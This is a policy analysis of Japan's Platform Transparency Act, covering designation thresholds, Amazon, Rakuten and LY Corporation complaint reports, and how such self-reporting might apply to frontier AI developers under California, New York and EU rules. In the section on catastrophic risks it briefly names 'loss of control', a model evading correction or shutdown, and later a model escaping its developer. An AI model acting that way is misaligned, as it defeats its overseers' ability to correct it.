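# Annual self-reporting by designated large developers as a way to regulate frontier AI safety

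## The regulatory design and where it comes from

Under annual self-reporting, the government designates the largest firms in a market and lets them choose most of their own safeguards, but requires each firm to report once a year on what it did. A ministry or agency reads the reports, publishes an evaluation and passes suspected violations to a separate enforcer. Japan has regulated online shopping malls this way since 2021, and a 2024 Japanese draft bill proposed much of the same method for developers of the most capable AI models. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws that impose reporting duties on those developers.

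The Japanese law is the Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Specified Digital Platforms (Platform Transparency Act). The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) administers it. The Act defines a digital platform as an online service that displays the goods of many sellers to many buyers and becomes more useful to each group as the other grows.

### The five steps

The procedure starts with designation, a formal decision that a named company falls under the law. Under Article 4 of the *Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Specified Digital Platforms* (Japanese Law Translation, 2020), the Cabinet decides which kinds of business are covered and how large they must be. A company above the size threshold must notify the minister, who then designates it. METI thus learns from the companies themselves which ones are large, and each of them knows that the duties apply to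 it.

Once a company is designated, Article 5 requires it to tell sellers the grounds on which it may turn them away, the main factors behind search rankings, what it does with their sales data and, ahead of time, any change in terms. Article 7 is looser. It requires the company to take whatever measures are necessary for "mutual understanding" with sellers and leaves the company to work out what those are. METI has published examples, but under Japanese Law Translation's *Guidelines on Measures to Be Taken by Specified Digital Platform Providers* no company has to follow them. The hope is that a company that knows its own business will build a better complaints desk or appeals procedure than a ministry could prescribe.

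Each year the company submits a report to METI describing its business, the complaints and disputes it handled, the disclosures it made and the measures it took, along with a self-evaluation. The guidelines also require it to explain why it considers its measures appropriate and effective. The report should reveal facts that only the company has, and managers who must defend their practices in writing have a reason to examine them first.

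METI then evaluates the company, using the report and any other evidence it has gathered. Article 10 lets any user tell METI that a platform is neglecting its duties, and forbids the platform from punishing users who do so. The minister may also consult users' associations and experts. METI must publish its evaluation with an outline of the company's report, and the company must try to improve in light of the result. Sellers, journalists and legislators can then cite an official judgement when they criticise the company, which may prefer to change before anyone orders it to.

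The last step is referral to the Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC), the competition authority. METI may ask the JFTC to act if it finds that a platform has broken the ban on unfair trade practices in the Antimonopoly Act, Japan's competition statute. Article 13 requires METI to make the request if the conduct affected several sellers, did them substantial harm or was otherwise serious. The JFTC can impose sanctions that METI cannot, but it decides for itself whether to use them, as Shibata and Wakui (2023) point out in *Agile Platform Regulation*. METI's own main power is the recommendation, a published formal request that the company take a stated measure.

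### Why Japan adopted it

When the government drew up the bill, Japan's online malls had sales of about 9 trillion yen and 990,000 sellers, and its app stores had sales of 1.7 trillion yen and more than 700,000 providers. METI's *Summary of Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Specified Digital Platforms* reports that 77 percent of sellers on one mall and 64 percent on another had to stay because they depended so heavily on sales there. For two app stores, the figures were 51 and 47 percent.

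Dependence of this kind lets a platform dictate terms. Wakui, in *Japan's agile responses to big tech?*, lists the concerns behind the bill. Platforms raised fees or brought in new payment systems, and sellers had to accept this or leave. Platforms also favoured their own goods in the rankings, used sellers' transaction data to sell competing products, and made demands about how prices on the mall should compare with prices elsewhere. METI took a narrower view, stressing that sellers could not find out why a platform rejected them or predict when terms would change, and that platforms had poor procedures for hearing them. The Act therefore deals with secrecy and poor procedure, and only indirectly with sellers' dependence on platforms.

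Japan already had a law that could apply to some of this conduct. The Antimonopoly Act prohibits "abuse of a superior bargaining position", which is, roughly, exploiting a weaker trading partner in a way that threatens fair competition. The practising lawyers Dokei, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) explain in *Recent Developments in Competition Law and Policy in the Digital Economy* that the JFTC does not have to show that the company has market power. But Wakui notes that the Act does not require platforms to be transparent and at best catches misrepresentation. The JFTC also used the law sparingly. The legal scholar Tsuchida counts only a small number of cases against platforms and considers their role marginal compared with enforcement in the European Union.

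The government took about two years to settle on reporting. In December 2018 METI, the JFTC and the communications ministry issued joint principles that called for transparency and fair competition, with due regard for innovation. By June 2019 the government was planning a bill and was worried that large technology firms were forcing contract terms on smaller partners, according to The Japan Times (2019). In early January 2020 officials were still considering whether to prohibit particular kinds of conduct, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2020). By the end of that month they had dropped the idea of a list of prohibitions to avoid hampering innovation, according to Sakamaki's (2020) *Japan's digital transparency bill to require big tech companies to report annually*. Google and Amazon questioned even the duty to report, according to PYMNTS's *Japan Passes Bill To Increase Big Tech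 Oversight*.

Parliament passed the bill in May 2020, and the Act took effect in February 2021. It first applied to malls and app stores. According to METI's *Digital Platforms*, it now covers malls and digital advertising, while a separate law on smartphone software has governed app stores since December 2025.

The drafters of the Japanese Act modeled it on a 2019 European Union regulation on how platforms treat business users, but left out the provision that allows associations of those users to go to court to stop violations. Most of the pressure on a platform therefore has to come through METI.

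### Co-regulation and agile governance

Article 3 of the Act sets out its philosophy. Policy must build on the platforms' "voluntary and proactive efforts", while "keeping the involvement of the state and other regulation to the minimum necessary". The guidelines call this co-regulation, meaning that the government sets the framework and the companies supply the details. Shibata and Wakui found no role in the Act for a state-backed industry code of conduct written by a trade association, and no significant role for any association. In their reading, co-regulation here means that each platform reflects on its own practices while METI nudges it, mainly by publishing reviews.

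METI's theory behind this design was "agile governance", which came from a study group it set up in 2019 to rethink regulation for an economy full of connected, partly autonomous systems. METI (2021) uses the term for a model in which governments, businesses and citizens keep analysing their situation, set goals, design systems to reach them and revise those systems after discussing the results. In this model, laws should state goals, such as fair competition, and leave the methods to standards and guidelines that are easier to change. METI (2022) draws the process as two loops. In the inner loop, a company or agency checks whether its arrangements are meeting the goal and fixes them if they are not. In the outer loop, it reassesses the risks and the goal itself. The government acts as a facilitator, bringing the parties together and giving companies incentives to monitor themselves and share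 what they find.

The Platform Transparency Act fits the scheme fairly well. The yearly report and evaluation form an inner loop. METI can rewrite the guidelines in light of its evaluations, and the Act required the government to review it after about three years.

The study group distrusted ordinary regulation for several reasons. Technology changes so fast that detailed rules soon go out of date. Services cross national borders and the boundaries between ministries. When machines make decisions on their own, it can be hard to say who is responsible for an accident. Governments and other outsiders also find it increasingly difficult to follow what companies do in any detail.

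That last difficulty is a good reason to let the company, which has the information, design the safeguards and explain them. It is also a reason to doubt the explanation, because a ministry that cannot follow the company's operations will struggle to check an account of them. Shibata and Wakui at first expected the Act to fail on these grounds. They thought platforms had every incentive to stay opaque, METI had few officials to press them, and sellers would keep quiet for fear of retaliation. METI's first review, in December 2022, left them less pessimistic.

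### Frontier models and catastrophic risks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models by having computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts a vast body of text and other data well. Further training then shapes how it responds to people. Few companies can afford the computation, and laws usually define frontier models by how much of it was used to train them. Engineers don't write the model's abilities in by hand, so developers discover many of them by testing, and tests can miss some.

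Laws on frontier AI concentrate on catastrophic risks, meaning the possibility of a single event with a great many victims or enormous damage. California's SB 53, for instance, sets the mark at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage. Lawmakers have mainly had three dangers in mind:

- Weapons assistance: a model gives someone without specialist training the expert help needed to make, say, a biological or chemical weapon.
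- Cyberattack: a model breaks into computer systems, such as those that run hospitals or power grids, with little or no human direction.
- Loss of control: a model acts against its developer's intentions and evades attempts to correct it or shut it down.

Developers try to limit these risks by testing models for dangerous abilities, training them to refuse certain requests, watching how people use them and guarding the weights against theft. These methods change from one model to the next, which makes the argument for agile governance attractive here. METI's study group used AI as an example of a technology whose risks nobody can fully predict at the design stage, so people must keep redefining and managing them while the system is in use. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, also describes Japan's wider AI policy as an agile, "soft-law approach" focused on promoting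 innovation.

### The alternatives, and the question for frontier AI

Alternatives to annual self-reporting include licensing, fixed technical rules and liability. Under licensing, the usual system for new medicines, a developer may not release a model until a regulator approves it. This can prevent harm, but officials must be able to judge the model themselves, and their delays and mistakes can keep useful products from the public. Fixed technical rules, like those in a building code, are simpler to enforce if somebody knows which safeguards work and the answer stays the same for years, which the study group thought unlikely for digital technology. Liability makes the developer pay after harm occurs. It requires no inspectors, but victims have to show who caused the damage, and the damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns. Annual self-reporting requires less technical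 knowledge from the state than licensing or detailed rules do, and it can work before anyone gets hurt, but the state depends heavily on the company's own account.

Each of the five steps depends on conditions that may not hold for frontier AI. Designation needs a test that identifies the companies whose models could do the most damage. Letting a developer choose its own safeguards makes sense if the developer knows how to make its models safe, which is less certain than a shopping mall's ability to run a complaints desk. The yearly report has to include bad news, and the reviewer has to be able to tell when a developer has left it out. A referral is useful only if the enforcer has a law to apply and is willing to apply it.

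Sellers do much of the checking on shopping malls. Hundreds of thousands of them notice when a fee goes up or an account closes, and they can tell METI. The study group's 2022 report used a different case, Facebook, to show that some of a company's harmful effects are hard to notice from outside. Facebook's internal research had found that 13.5 percent of teenage girls on Instagram said the service made thoughts of suicide worse, and 17 percent said it made eating disorders worse. The public learned of these figures in 2021, after a former employee disclosed company documents.

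## How the law decides which companies must report

A company must report to METI each year only after it has been designated, so the sectors and thresholds that the Cabinet sets under Article 4 of the Platform Transparency Act largely determine which companies must report.

### From Cabinet Order to designation

The Act allows the Cabinet to measure a platform by its sales, number of users or other signs of size, but so far the Cabinet has used only sales. When it sets sectors and thresholds, Article 4(3) requires it to limit designation to "the minimum extent necessary", in the text published by Japanese Law Translation. It has to consider how widely the public uses a kind of platform, whether a few companies have most of that use, how much the sellers need protection and whether another law already serves the same purpose. METI drafts the order and may ask platforms and sellers for documents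 while it does so. The Cabinet therefore decides the contentious question of which markets deserve attention once for a whole sector, which leaves the minister little to decide about any single company except whether its sales are high enough.

For online malls, the threshold is 300 billion yen of domestic sales in a fiscal year (April to March). Japanese Law Translation's *Cabinet Order for Specifying the Business Category and Scale* (2021) counts both outside sellers' sales on the mall and the platform's own. The sellers must mainly be businesses, the buyers mainly consumers, and the goods must include food, drink or daily necessities. This definition excludes flea-market apps for private sellers and sites that only book hotels, regardless of their size.

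METI's *Ordinance for Enforcement of the Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness* excludes a platform's own sales from the total if outside sellers' sales are far smaller. A supermarket chain that sold 400 billion yen of its own groceries online and 10 billion yen for outside sellers would therefore be counted as having 10 billion yen in sales. This is sensible because the Act exists to protect the outside sellers.

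The Act covers a company that shows advertisements on its own search pages or social network if its yearly domestic advertising sales reach 100 billion yen. For a company that places advertisements on other people's websites, the threshold is 50 billion yen. In both cases, the company must mainly use bidding to decide whose advertisement appears or who shows it. App stores had a threshold of 200 billion yen until they left the scheme in December 2025.

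Companies above a threshold must notify METI by the end of April, a month after the fiscal year closes. A company that fails to notify, or gives false figures, risks a fine of up to 500,000 yen, or about 3,500 dollars. The fine is too small to deter a large company, but sales of this size are hard to hide from investors, tax officials and sellers, and Article 12 lets METI demand reports and inspect offices to decide which companies to designate.

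The minister designates a company by serving a document on it, after first giving it notice under Japan's general law on administrative procedure. If METI cannot serve the document on a company abroad in the ordinary way, it can post a notice on its own notice board, and the law treats the document as served after six weeks.

It is harder for a company to leave the list than to join it. Under Article 11, the minister revokes a designation if the company closes the platform, or if its sales fall below the threshold and clearly will not recover. One year below the threshold isn't enough, so a company whose sales hover around it keeps its duties.

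### The companies on the list

METI made its first designations on 1 April 2021, two months after the Act took effect. Clifford Chance's *Japan's digital platform regulations* (2021) lists six companies: Amazon Japan, Rakuten and Yahoo Japan for their online malls, and Apple, its subsidiary iTunes K.K. and Google for their app stores. The Cabinet extended the Act to digital advertising in August 2022, and METI designated Google, Meta and Yahoo Japan that October, according to its *Designation of Digital Platform Providers Subject to Specific Regulations* (2022). Yahoo Japan has since become part of LY Corporation.

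Two companies have joined since then because they grew. METI designated TikTok on 27 June 2025, after its yearly revenue in Japan passed the advertising threshold (MLex, *TikTok now regulated under Japan's digital-platforms law*, 2025). It designated eBay Japan, which runs the beauty and fashion mall Qoo10, on 12 June 2026 because the company's domestic sales exceeded 300 billion yen in the year to March (MLex, *EBay Japan designated under Japan digital transparency law*, 2026). Qoo10 is unlikely to drop off the list soon, since it expects sales of 350 billion yen in 2026 and is aiming for more than 500 billion in 2029 (鳥栖, *eBayのECモール「Qoo10」が流通総額「3500億円→5000億円」へ向けて1000億円を投資へ*, 2026).

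Slides from the Cabinet Secretariat give the list as it stood in 2026:

| Sector | Yearly domestic threshold | Designated companies |
|---|---|---|
| General online malls | 300 billion yen of goods sold | Amazon Japan (Amazon.co.jp), Rakuten Group (Rakuten Ichiba), LY Corporation (Yahoo! Shopping), eBay Japan (Qoo10) |
| Advertising on the company's own pages | 100 billion yen of advertising sales | Google, Meta, LY Corporation, TikTok |
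| Advertising placed on other websites | 50 billion yen of advertising sales | Google |

App stores are missing because they now come under the smartphone law, the Act on Promotion of Competition in Specified Smartphone Software. The JFTC administers that law, which forbids certain conduct outright, such as blocking rivals from the market. It also measures size by users rather than sales. Digital Policy Alert's *Japan*, a register of regulatory changes, records that the draft order of October 2024 set the threshold at 40 million monthly users. A user threshold covers free services such as browsers, which a sales threshold would miss.

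Designating companies by yearly sales is slow. TikTok crossed the sales threshold in the fiscal year that ended in March 2025. Its reporting duty began in fiscal 2026, according to METI's *Evaluation of Transparency and Fairness for Specified Digital Platforms Compiled* (2025). The first draft evaluation to cover it came out on 20 November 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *Meta広告のアカウント停止相談、4月に221件 経産省が巨大IT6社の評価案* (2026), almost 20 months after the end of the year in which TikTok crossed the threshold. The same draft leaves out eBay Japan, whose first report is due in 2027. Sellers can probably tolerate that delay because a mall becomes important to them over years, but a frontier developer can release several generations of models in 20 months.

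### The objection that the list singles out American firms

ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, argues in *Japan's Self-Reporting Rules* that a sales threshold results in "a form of de facto discrimination", even though it looks neutral, because nearly all the platforms under the Act are American and Japanese ones are not covered. It estimates that compliance costs each platform 150 to 200 million yen a year, and adds that American firms have to adapt worldwide systems to produce explanations for one country.

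Two of the three online malls on the first list in 2021, Rakuten and Yahoo Japan, were Japanese. LY Corporation now reports on both its mall and its advertising. Of the seven companies on the current list, four belong to American groups, two are Japanese and one, TikTok, has a Chinese parent. The strongest evidence that the threshold was not meant to burden American companies is Qoo10, an American-owned mall that had no reporting duties for the Act's first five years, while its larger Japanese rivals did.

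ITIF has a better argument about the choice of sectors, though it words the argument differently. The Cabinet decides which markets to regulate, and in some of them every large company is American. Only Apple and Google ever met the app store threshold, and Google is the only company in the category for advertising on other websites. The smartphone law continues the pattern. The Nation's *Japan FTC to Regulate Google, Apple under New Smartphone Law* (2025) reports that the JFTC designated only Google, Apple and Apple's Japanese subsidiary. But showing discrimination would require a Japanese company of similar size and power that the Cabinet had left out, and ITIF names none.

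Some costs fall more heavily on foreign firms. A platform must supply Japanese translations of its terms and appoint someone in Japan to deal with sellers, which Rakuten would do anyway. But even ITIF's higher figure of 200 million yen is less than 0.1 percent of the value of goods sold on a mall at the threshold. The mall keeps only part of those sales as fees, so the cost is a larger, though still small, share of its own income.

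A Japanese list of AI developers would be harder to defend in this way. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that companies build the most capable models mostly in the United States and China. If Japan borrowed California's threshold, its first list would probably contain only foreign companies, with no Japanese company like Rakuten to cite.

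### The tests for AI developers

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act apply to a developer as soon as it fits the definition, without a designation step, and the developer has to work out for itself whether it does. Japan's 2024 draft bill would have had the government designate developers.

Both state laws begin with the computation used in training. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is one elementary calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Engineers have a rule of thumb for estimating the total:

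operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text, usually short words or parts of words, that the developer trains the model on. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26, operations. The rule fits models that use all their parameters on every token. For models that use only some of them at a time, engineers count only the active ones.

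The second part of the test is revenue. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework. New York adopted California's two thresholds when it amended the RAISE Act in March 2026 (Mondaq, 2026). The New York law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so it can apply to a developer with no office there.

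New York also requires something close to registration. A large frontier developer must file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, giving its names, its addresses and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5 percent or more. It must renew the statement every two years or when ownership changes. The office will have a list of the companies that consider themselves covered, but it will have to identify any other covered companies itself.

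It could be difficult to tell which companies have crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations, because developers often keep their training computation secret. Schwab and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates, which placed the French developer Mistral and Canada's Cohere below the threshold in July 2026. Few people outside a developer can check how long its computers ran on a particular model. A mall also reports its own sales, but auditors check its accounts, and sellers and competitors have a fair idea of its size.

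The European Union combines an automatic test with a power to designate. Article 51 of its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The threshold is a tenth of the American figure, and there is no revenue test. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, but may argue that the model is an exception and poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission considers evidence such as test results, the model's size and the number of users.

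The EU decides which models have extra duties, while Japan decides which companies do. Under the EU's approach, a developer might therefore have extra duties for one model but not for several others. The Commission also doesn't have to wait for the end of a fiscal year before deciding. But its job is harder than METI's, because it must judge what a model can do, while METI only has to check a sales figure.

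### Three invented companies

Suppose three laboratories each offer a model in Europe, and the three models are equally good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Aldwick earns 20 billion dollars a year, one billion of it in Japan, and used 5 × 10^26 operations to train its model.

Birchmoor has 40 employees in San Francisco and earns $30 million. It trained its model with only 8 × 10^24 operations because it found a more efficient training method and trained partly on the answers of larger models.

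Corvane is based outside the United States, the European Union and Japan. It used 2 × 10^26 operations to train its model and publishes the weights, so anyone can download and run the model without Corvane's help. It earns 200 million dollars, mostly from consulting.

The last column of the table shows a hypothetical Japanese-style threshold for AI, set at 100 billion yen (about 700 million dollars) of yearly sales in Japan.

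| Company | California and New York | European Union | Japanese-style sales threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldwick | Covered, with the heavier duties | Covered | Covered |
| Birchmoor | Not covered | Covered only if the Commission designates the model | Not covered |
| Corvane | Covered, with the lighter duties, if the state law reaches it | Covered | Not covered |

Every test covers Aldwick, which probably also has the most safety staff and the most to lose from a scandal. Birchmoor would be covered only if the Commission designated it, and the company has no duty to tell the Commission about a model below 10^25 operations. Someone would have to test the model, realise how capable it was and persuade officials to act.

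If a hospital in New York runs a downloaded copy of Corvane's model, the model is arguably "operating" in the state, but Corvane has no office there and little income from it, so a fine would be hard to collect. The revenue test also exempts Corvane from publishing a safety framework, even though it used twice the computation that defines a frontier model. Releasing the model for free does not exempt Corvane in Europe, because the AI Act's exemptions for open models do not cover those with systemic risk.

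A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold nothing has no revenue, so it is not a large frontier developer in either state, no matter what it trains or how much it uses its models internally.

Lawmakers chose a revenue threshold to keep start-ups from spending scarce money on paperwork. They chose training computation because a developer can predict it before building a model, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models, so computation is a rough guide to capability.

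Sales are nevertheless a much better guide to a mall's power than revenue or computation is to a model's danger. Sellers stay on a mall because the customers are there, and the mall's sales directly measure the business a seller would lose by leaving. As sales rise, sellers depend on the mall more and it can treat them worse, which is what worries the legislator. Sales measure this power only roughly, since a craft mall with 50 billion yen of sales might have complete power over its potters and still fall far below the threshold.

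Revenue measures how many people pay for a model, but a catastrophe might need only one user, or none if the model escapes its developer's control. Computation is a closer measure of risk, but as training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with fewer operations each year, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models. As computation becomes cheaper and more companies can afford 10^26 operations, the threshold also starts to cover models that are no longer near the frontier. Neither measure reflects how well the developer has secured the weights or how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests.

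Mistakes also do more harm in AI. If METI misses a mall with 290 billion yen of sales, some sellers go without an explanation for a closed account until the mall grows a little and METI adds it to the list the following June. If a regulator misses Corvane, it can designate the company a year later, but by then thousands of people may have copies of the weights.

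## What Japan's platforms put in their yearly reports

Each May, two months after the fiscal year closes, a designated company reports to METI on its binding disclosures under Article 5 of the Platform Transparency Act and the measures it has chosen under Article 7. METI can check much of the disclosure by reading the platform's website and the notices it sends, but it has a much harder time checking whether a complaints desk treats people fairly.

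### Binding disclosure and self-chosen measures

Platforms must keep some of the information in Article 5 available at all times. Sellers must be able to find out, for example, whether paying for advertising affects search rankings, which extra services the platform makes them buy, how to get data on their own sales and how to complain. Shoppers must be able to see the main ranking factors and how the platform uses data on their searches and purchases.

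A platform that removes a listing also has to tell the seller what it has done and why. If it closes the seller's whole account, it normally has to give its reasons at least 30 days ahead. The text published by Japanese Law Translation makes an exception where disclosure would harm shoppers, and lets METI add others by ministerial order.

METI's guidelines under Article 7 cover four areas: fair procedures, complaint handling, a manager in Japan who deals with sellers and officials, and ways to take sellers' views into account.

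METI can recommend changes under either article, but it can follow up with a binding order only under Article 5. If a platform closes a seller's account without notice, the seller can point to a rule that the platform broke. If the platform gave proper notice but answered the seller's appeal with a form letter, METI would have to argue that the appeals procedure was inadequate, and could only recommend a better one.

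Article 9(1) requires the company to outline its business, report on its complaint handling, disclosures and measures, and evaluate itself on all three.

### What Amazon reports about complaints

Amazon Japan's *令和６年度 特定デジタルプラットフォーム提供者による定期報告書（概要）* (2025) is the public summary of the report the company filed on 30 May 2025. It covers fiscal 2024, the year to March 2025, and runs to 39 pages plus sample notices to sellers. The table compares its main figures with those in the previous year's summary, *令和 5 年度 特定デジタルプラットフォーム提供者による定期報告書概要* (2024).

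| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints from sellers | 69,107 | 85,235 |
| Complaints as a share of all seller enquiries | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Average time to handle a complaint | 14.46 days | 6.83 days |
| Complaints resolved within 24 hours | 37.5% | 44.9% |
| Share of complaints that went to the teams that suspend listings and accounts | 52% | 34% |
| Contested suspensions and similar measures that Amazon upheld | 69% | 68% |
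| Disputes | 9 | 15 |

Amazon counts a complaint whenever a seller expresses dissatisfaction with its services, its replies, a change in terms or a measure such as a suspension. It counts an exchange of messages about one problem as one case. In fiscal 2024, 57 percent of complaints concerned listings and how products appeared, and 20 percent concerned orders, packing and delivery.

Total complaints rose by 23 percent. Of the two main channels, the teams that suspend listings and accounts received fewer complaints, down from roughly 36,000 to 29,000, while Technical Support, the general help desk, received more, up from about 33,000 to 56,000. Amazon says that it resolved 88 percent of the help desk complaints to the seller's satisfaction, but it doesn't explain how it measured satisfaction.

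The dispute figures are harder to compare across years because Amazon changed its definition of a dispute. In fiscal 2023 it included any objection to one of its decisions that a seller sent by post. In fiscal 2024 a letter counted only if it made a legal claim or hinted at legal action. Two of the 15 disputes in fiscal 2024 were still in court when the year ended. Amazon kept to its original decision in only about a third of the others that it settled during the year. That share is much lower than for ordinary complaints about suspensions, but the difference may not mean much because there were at most 13 cases.

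### What Amazon says about its own measures

Most of the summary describes procedures. The department that suspends sellers is separate from the one that sells Amazon's own goods, so that it has less reason to favour those goods. A separate audit team checks its decisions, and when Amazon finds it shouldn't have acted against a seller, two auditors review the case independently. Amazon scores sellers' compliance with its rules on a dashboard, so they can spot problems early. It usually announces changes to its terms at least 15 days ahead, and changes to its warehousing and delivery fees three months ahead.

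In a few cases, a procedure led to a change. Amazon had announced a fee for products with low stock, and sellers objected. From June 2024 it exempted some low-volume products with uneven demand, such as seasonal goods. In May 2024 it also moved the job of manager in Japan from its compliance team to its legal department, to make the manager more independent.

After each group of measures, Amazon explains in a paragraph why it considers them appropriate and effective. It doesn't grade or score them, and its reasons mostly repeat the procedures. For example, it considers its ways of listening to sellers effective partly because sellers have many ways to send in their opinions. It aims to answer appeals within 24 to 48 hours but doesn't report how often it does.

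The weakest reasoning concerns suspensions. Amazon lifted about 32 percent of the measures that sellers contested, or roughly 9,000 in a year if each complaint concerned one decision. It takes this as evidence that its appeals process works. That may be so, but the reversals also suggest that many of the original decisions were wrong. The summary doesn't give the total number of suspensions or any estimate of how many sellers gave up without appealing, both of which are needed to judge how often Amazon gets these decisions wrong.

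The self-evaluation is more informative where Amazon answers requests from METI's previous evaluation. For example, METI had asked for a full account of returns and refunds, and Amazon supplied one. If a seller ships its own goods, the seller decides whether to refund the customer. A dissatisfied customer can then claim under Amazon's guarantee, and if Amazon pays, it deducts the money from the seller's account. The seller has 30 days to contest this. For goods in Amazon's warehouses, Amazon inspects the return and decides on the refund.

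METI had also asked why Amazon reported no favouring of its own products. Amazon replied that its search results favour the products customers are likely to choose, regardless of who sells them, and that its lawyers check any change in the ranking factors. It offered no test results to support this. It declined another request, saying it is not considering an independent procedure for disputes between sellers because its involvement might complicate them.

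As METI asks for more, the reports grow, and some businesses object. The industry group Japan Association of New Economy (2025) commented that METI's evaluations must not add de facto duties that the law doesn't contain. It wanted METI to rely only on facts METI had verified and to cite the provision behind each judgement. This is fair, particularly when METI asks a company to show that it doesn't do something, such as favour its own goods. But companies have little reason to raise awkward subjects unprompted in a self-evaluation, and without METI's requests Amazon's would have been mostly a list of procedures.

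### Who decides what the public sees

Amazon gives METI the total sales on its mall and the number of Japanese sellers, but the contents page of its report marks both figures as not public. The text explains how Amazon calculated them without giving them. The seller count, for instance, covers every account that sold at least one yen's worth of goods during the year. Without these figures, outsiders can't work out how many complaints there were per seller, or whether complaints grew faster than the mall did.

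Amazon also leaves out the number of complaints on each subject that METI had criticised. METI first asked for this breakdown in its February 2025 evaluation, after Amazon had nothing to report under the corresponding heading in its fiscal 2023 summary. METI therefore learned more than it had the year before, but sellers and researchers did not.

METI must publish the outline of each report, but in practice Amazon decides what goes into the outline. In its cover note for fiscal 2023, Amazon says it chose what it judged publishable after consulting METI. In the fiscal 2024 note, Amazon again describes the contents as what it judged publishable but doesn't mention consulting METI. METI may have become less involved, or Amazon may only have shortened the note. In both years Amazon made the final choice and withheld the same two business figures without giving a reason.

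### Complaint counts at Rakuten and LY Corporation

Amazon's complaint figures look high only because its two Japanese competitors, Rakuten and LY Corporation (which runs Yahoo! Shopping), reported almost no complaints. The two competitors' figures come from METI's December 2025 evaluation of online malls, *2025年度 デジタルプラットフォームの透明性・公正性に関する評価（オンラインモール分野）*.

| Company | Seller enquiries, fiscal 2024 | Complaints reported | Share |
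|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Japan | about 2.9 million | 85,235 | 2.9% |
| Rakuten | 370,135 | 144 | 0.039% |
| LY Corporation | 336,233 | 8 | 0.002% |

The companies probably log enquiries differently, but that could hardly explain a difference this large. At Amazon's rate, Rakuten would have had more than 10,000 complaints.

Rakuten and LY Corporation had counted correctly, but they had defined "complaint" so narrowly that hardly anything qualified. At Rakuten, a seller had to show that something the company did or failed to do had impaired the seller's position under the contract or use of the service, and that this had caused the seller specific financial damage. The complaint also counted only if Rakuten could solve the problem by applying its rules fairly, so an objection that a rule itself was unfair would not have qualified. LY Corporation similarly required that the seller had suffered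 a disadvantage or loss because of the company and was questioning whether it had applied its rules properly.

Article 9 requires companies to report on complaints, but the Act doesn't define "complaint". Both companies could therefore file figures that were correct by their own definitions but gave METI very little information.

METI found the problem in stages. In its evaluation of February 2025 it asked Rakuten to include complaints that arrived anywhere in the company, not only at its dedicated complaints desk. Rakuten then searched the records of three other desks as well. The dedicated desk had received 12 messages all year, nine of which counted as complaints. The desk for rule violations added 92, the desk for terminated contracts 35, and the call centre, with 367,885 enquiries, only eight. METI praised the wider search, but it was now obvious that the definition was filtering out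 nearly everything. (METI's evaluation gives Rakuten's share as 0.00389 percent, a tenth of the correct figure, so nobody seems to have checked the division.)

METI also had evidence from an advice desk it funds for sellers, which received 203 consultations about Rakuten and 166 about LY Corporation in fiscal 2024. METI reasoned that most of these sellers had already complained to the company without success, and that the companies must therefore have received many more complaints. In METI's survey of sellers, about a fifth said they had sent Rakuten a complaint or enquiry, and nearly a tenth said they had appealed against a removed listing and received no satisfactory explanation.

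METI then sent both companies two rounds of written questions. The more damaging answers came from LY Corporation, which disclosed that in fiscal 2023 sellers had lodged 175 appeals: 26 against deleted products, 25 against suspended shops and 124 against expulsion from the mall. Its complaint count for that year was lower than the eight it reported for fiscal 2024, so at least 167 of these appeals had not been counted as complaints. In its yearly report, the company had attributed the low numbers to clearer guidelines, stricter action against dishonest shops and a lack of major system failures.

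Both companies said they couldn't easily produce better figures. Rakuten told METI that it sorted messages only into "complaints" and "other", but also that its call centre labelled them as complaints, claims, opinions or requests and stored them in a database. LY Corporation said it didn't sort its other messages by content and doubted that a precise count of every opinion would be worth much. METI replied that the records seemed good enough to separate plain questions from objections and appeals. It considers an appeal against a removed listing or a closed account clearly a complaint, and it asked both companies to widen their definitions. LY Corporation had already begun to review its definition.

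In 2026, the Cabinet Secretariat's slides on the Act, *デジタルプラットフォーム取引透明化法のポイント*, again listed proper counting and reporting of complaints as a review theme for both companies, as a follow-up to the year before. For LY Corporation, the theme covers its advertising business as well as its mall.

Both companies could make their records look clean without lying, so a stiffer penalty for false reports would not have helped. METI noticed because it could also hear from the sellers, some of whom had contacted its advice desk. A reporting law for AI developers would face the same problem if it let each developer decide what counts as an incident. An outsider could compare the developers' numbers, as with the three malls, but a low number might mean a safe model, a narrow definition or poor monitoring. Defining "incident" in the law would solve only part of the problem, because each developer would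 still decide which events fit the definition.

### What the reports cost

ITIF attributes its estimate of 150 to 200 million yen a year per platform to a METI follow-up survey of July 2022. METI had not yet finished its first yearly review then, so the figure would reflect very little experience. It also includes the cost of local reporting systems, internal surveys and disclosures to regulators, not just of writing the report.

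*規制の事後評価書* (2026), METI's March review of the Act's costs and effects, contains no figure for what companies spend. METI considers the cost too difficult to quantify, as it did before the law was passed. If its own survey had produced a figure in 2022, the review would probably include it, so the cost estimate is best treated as ITIF's own.

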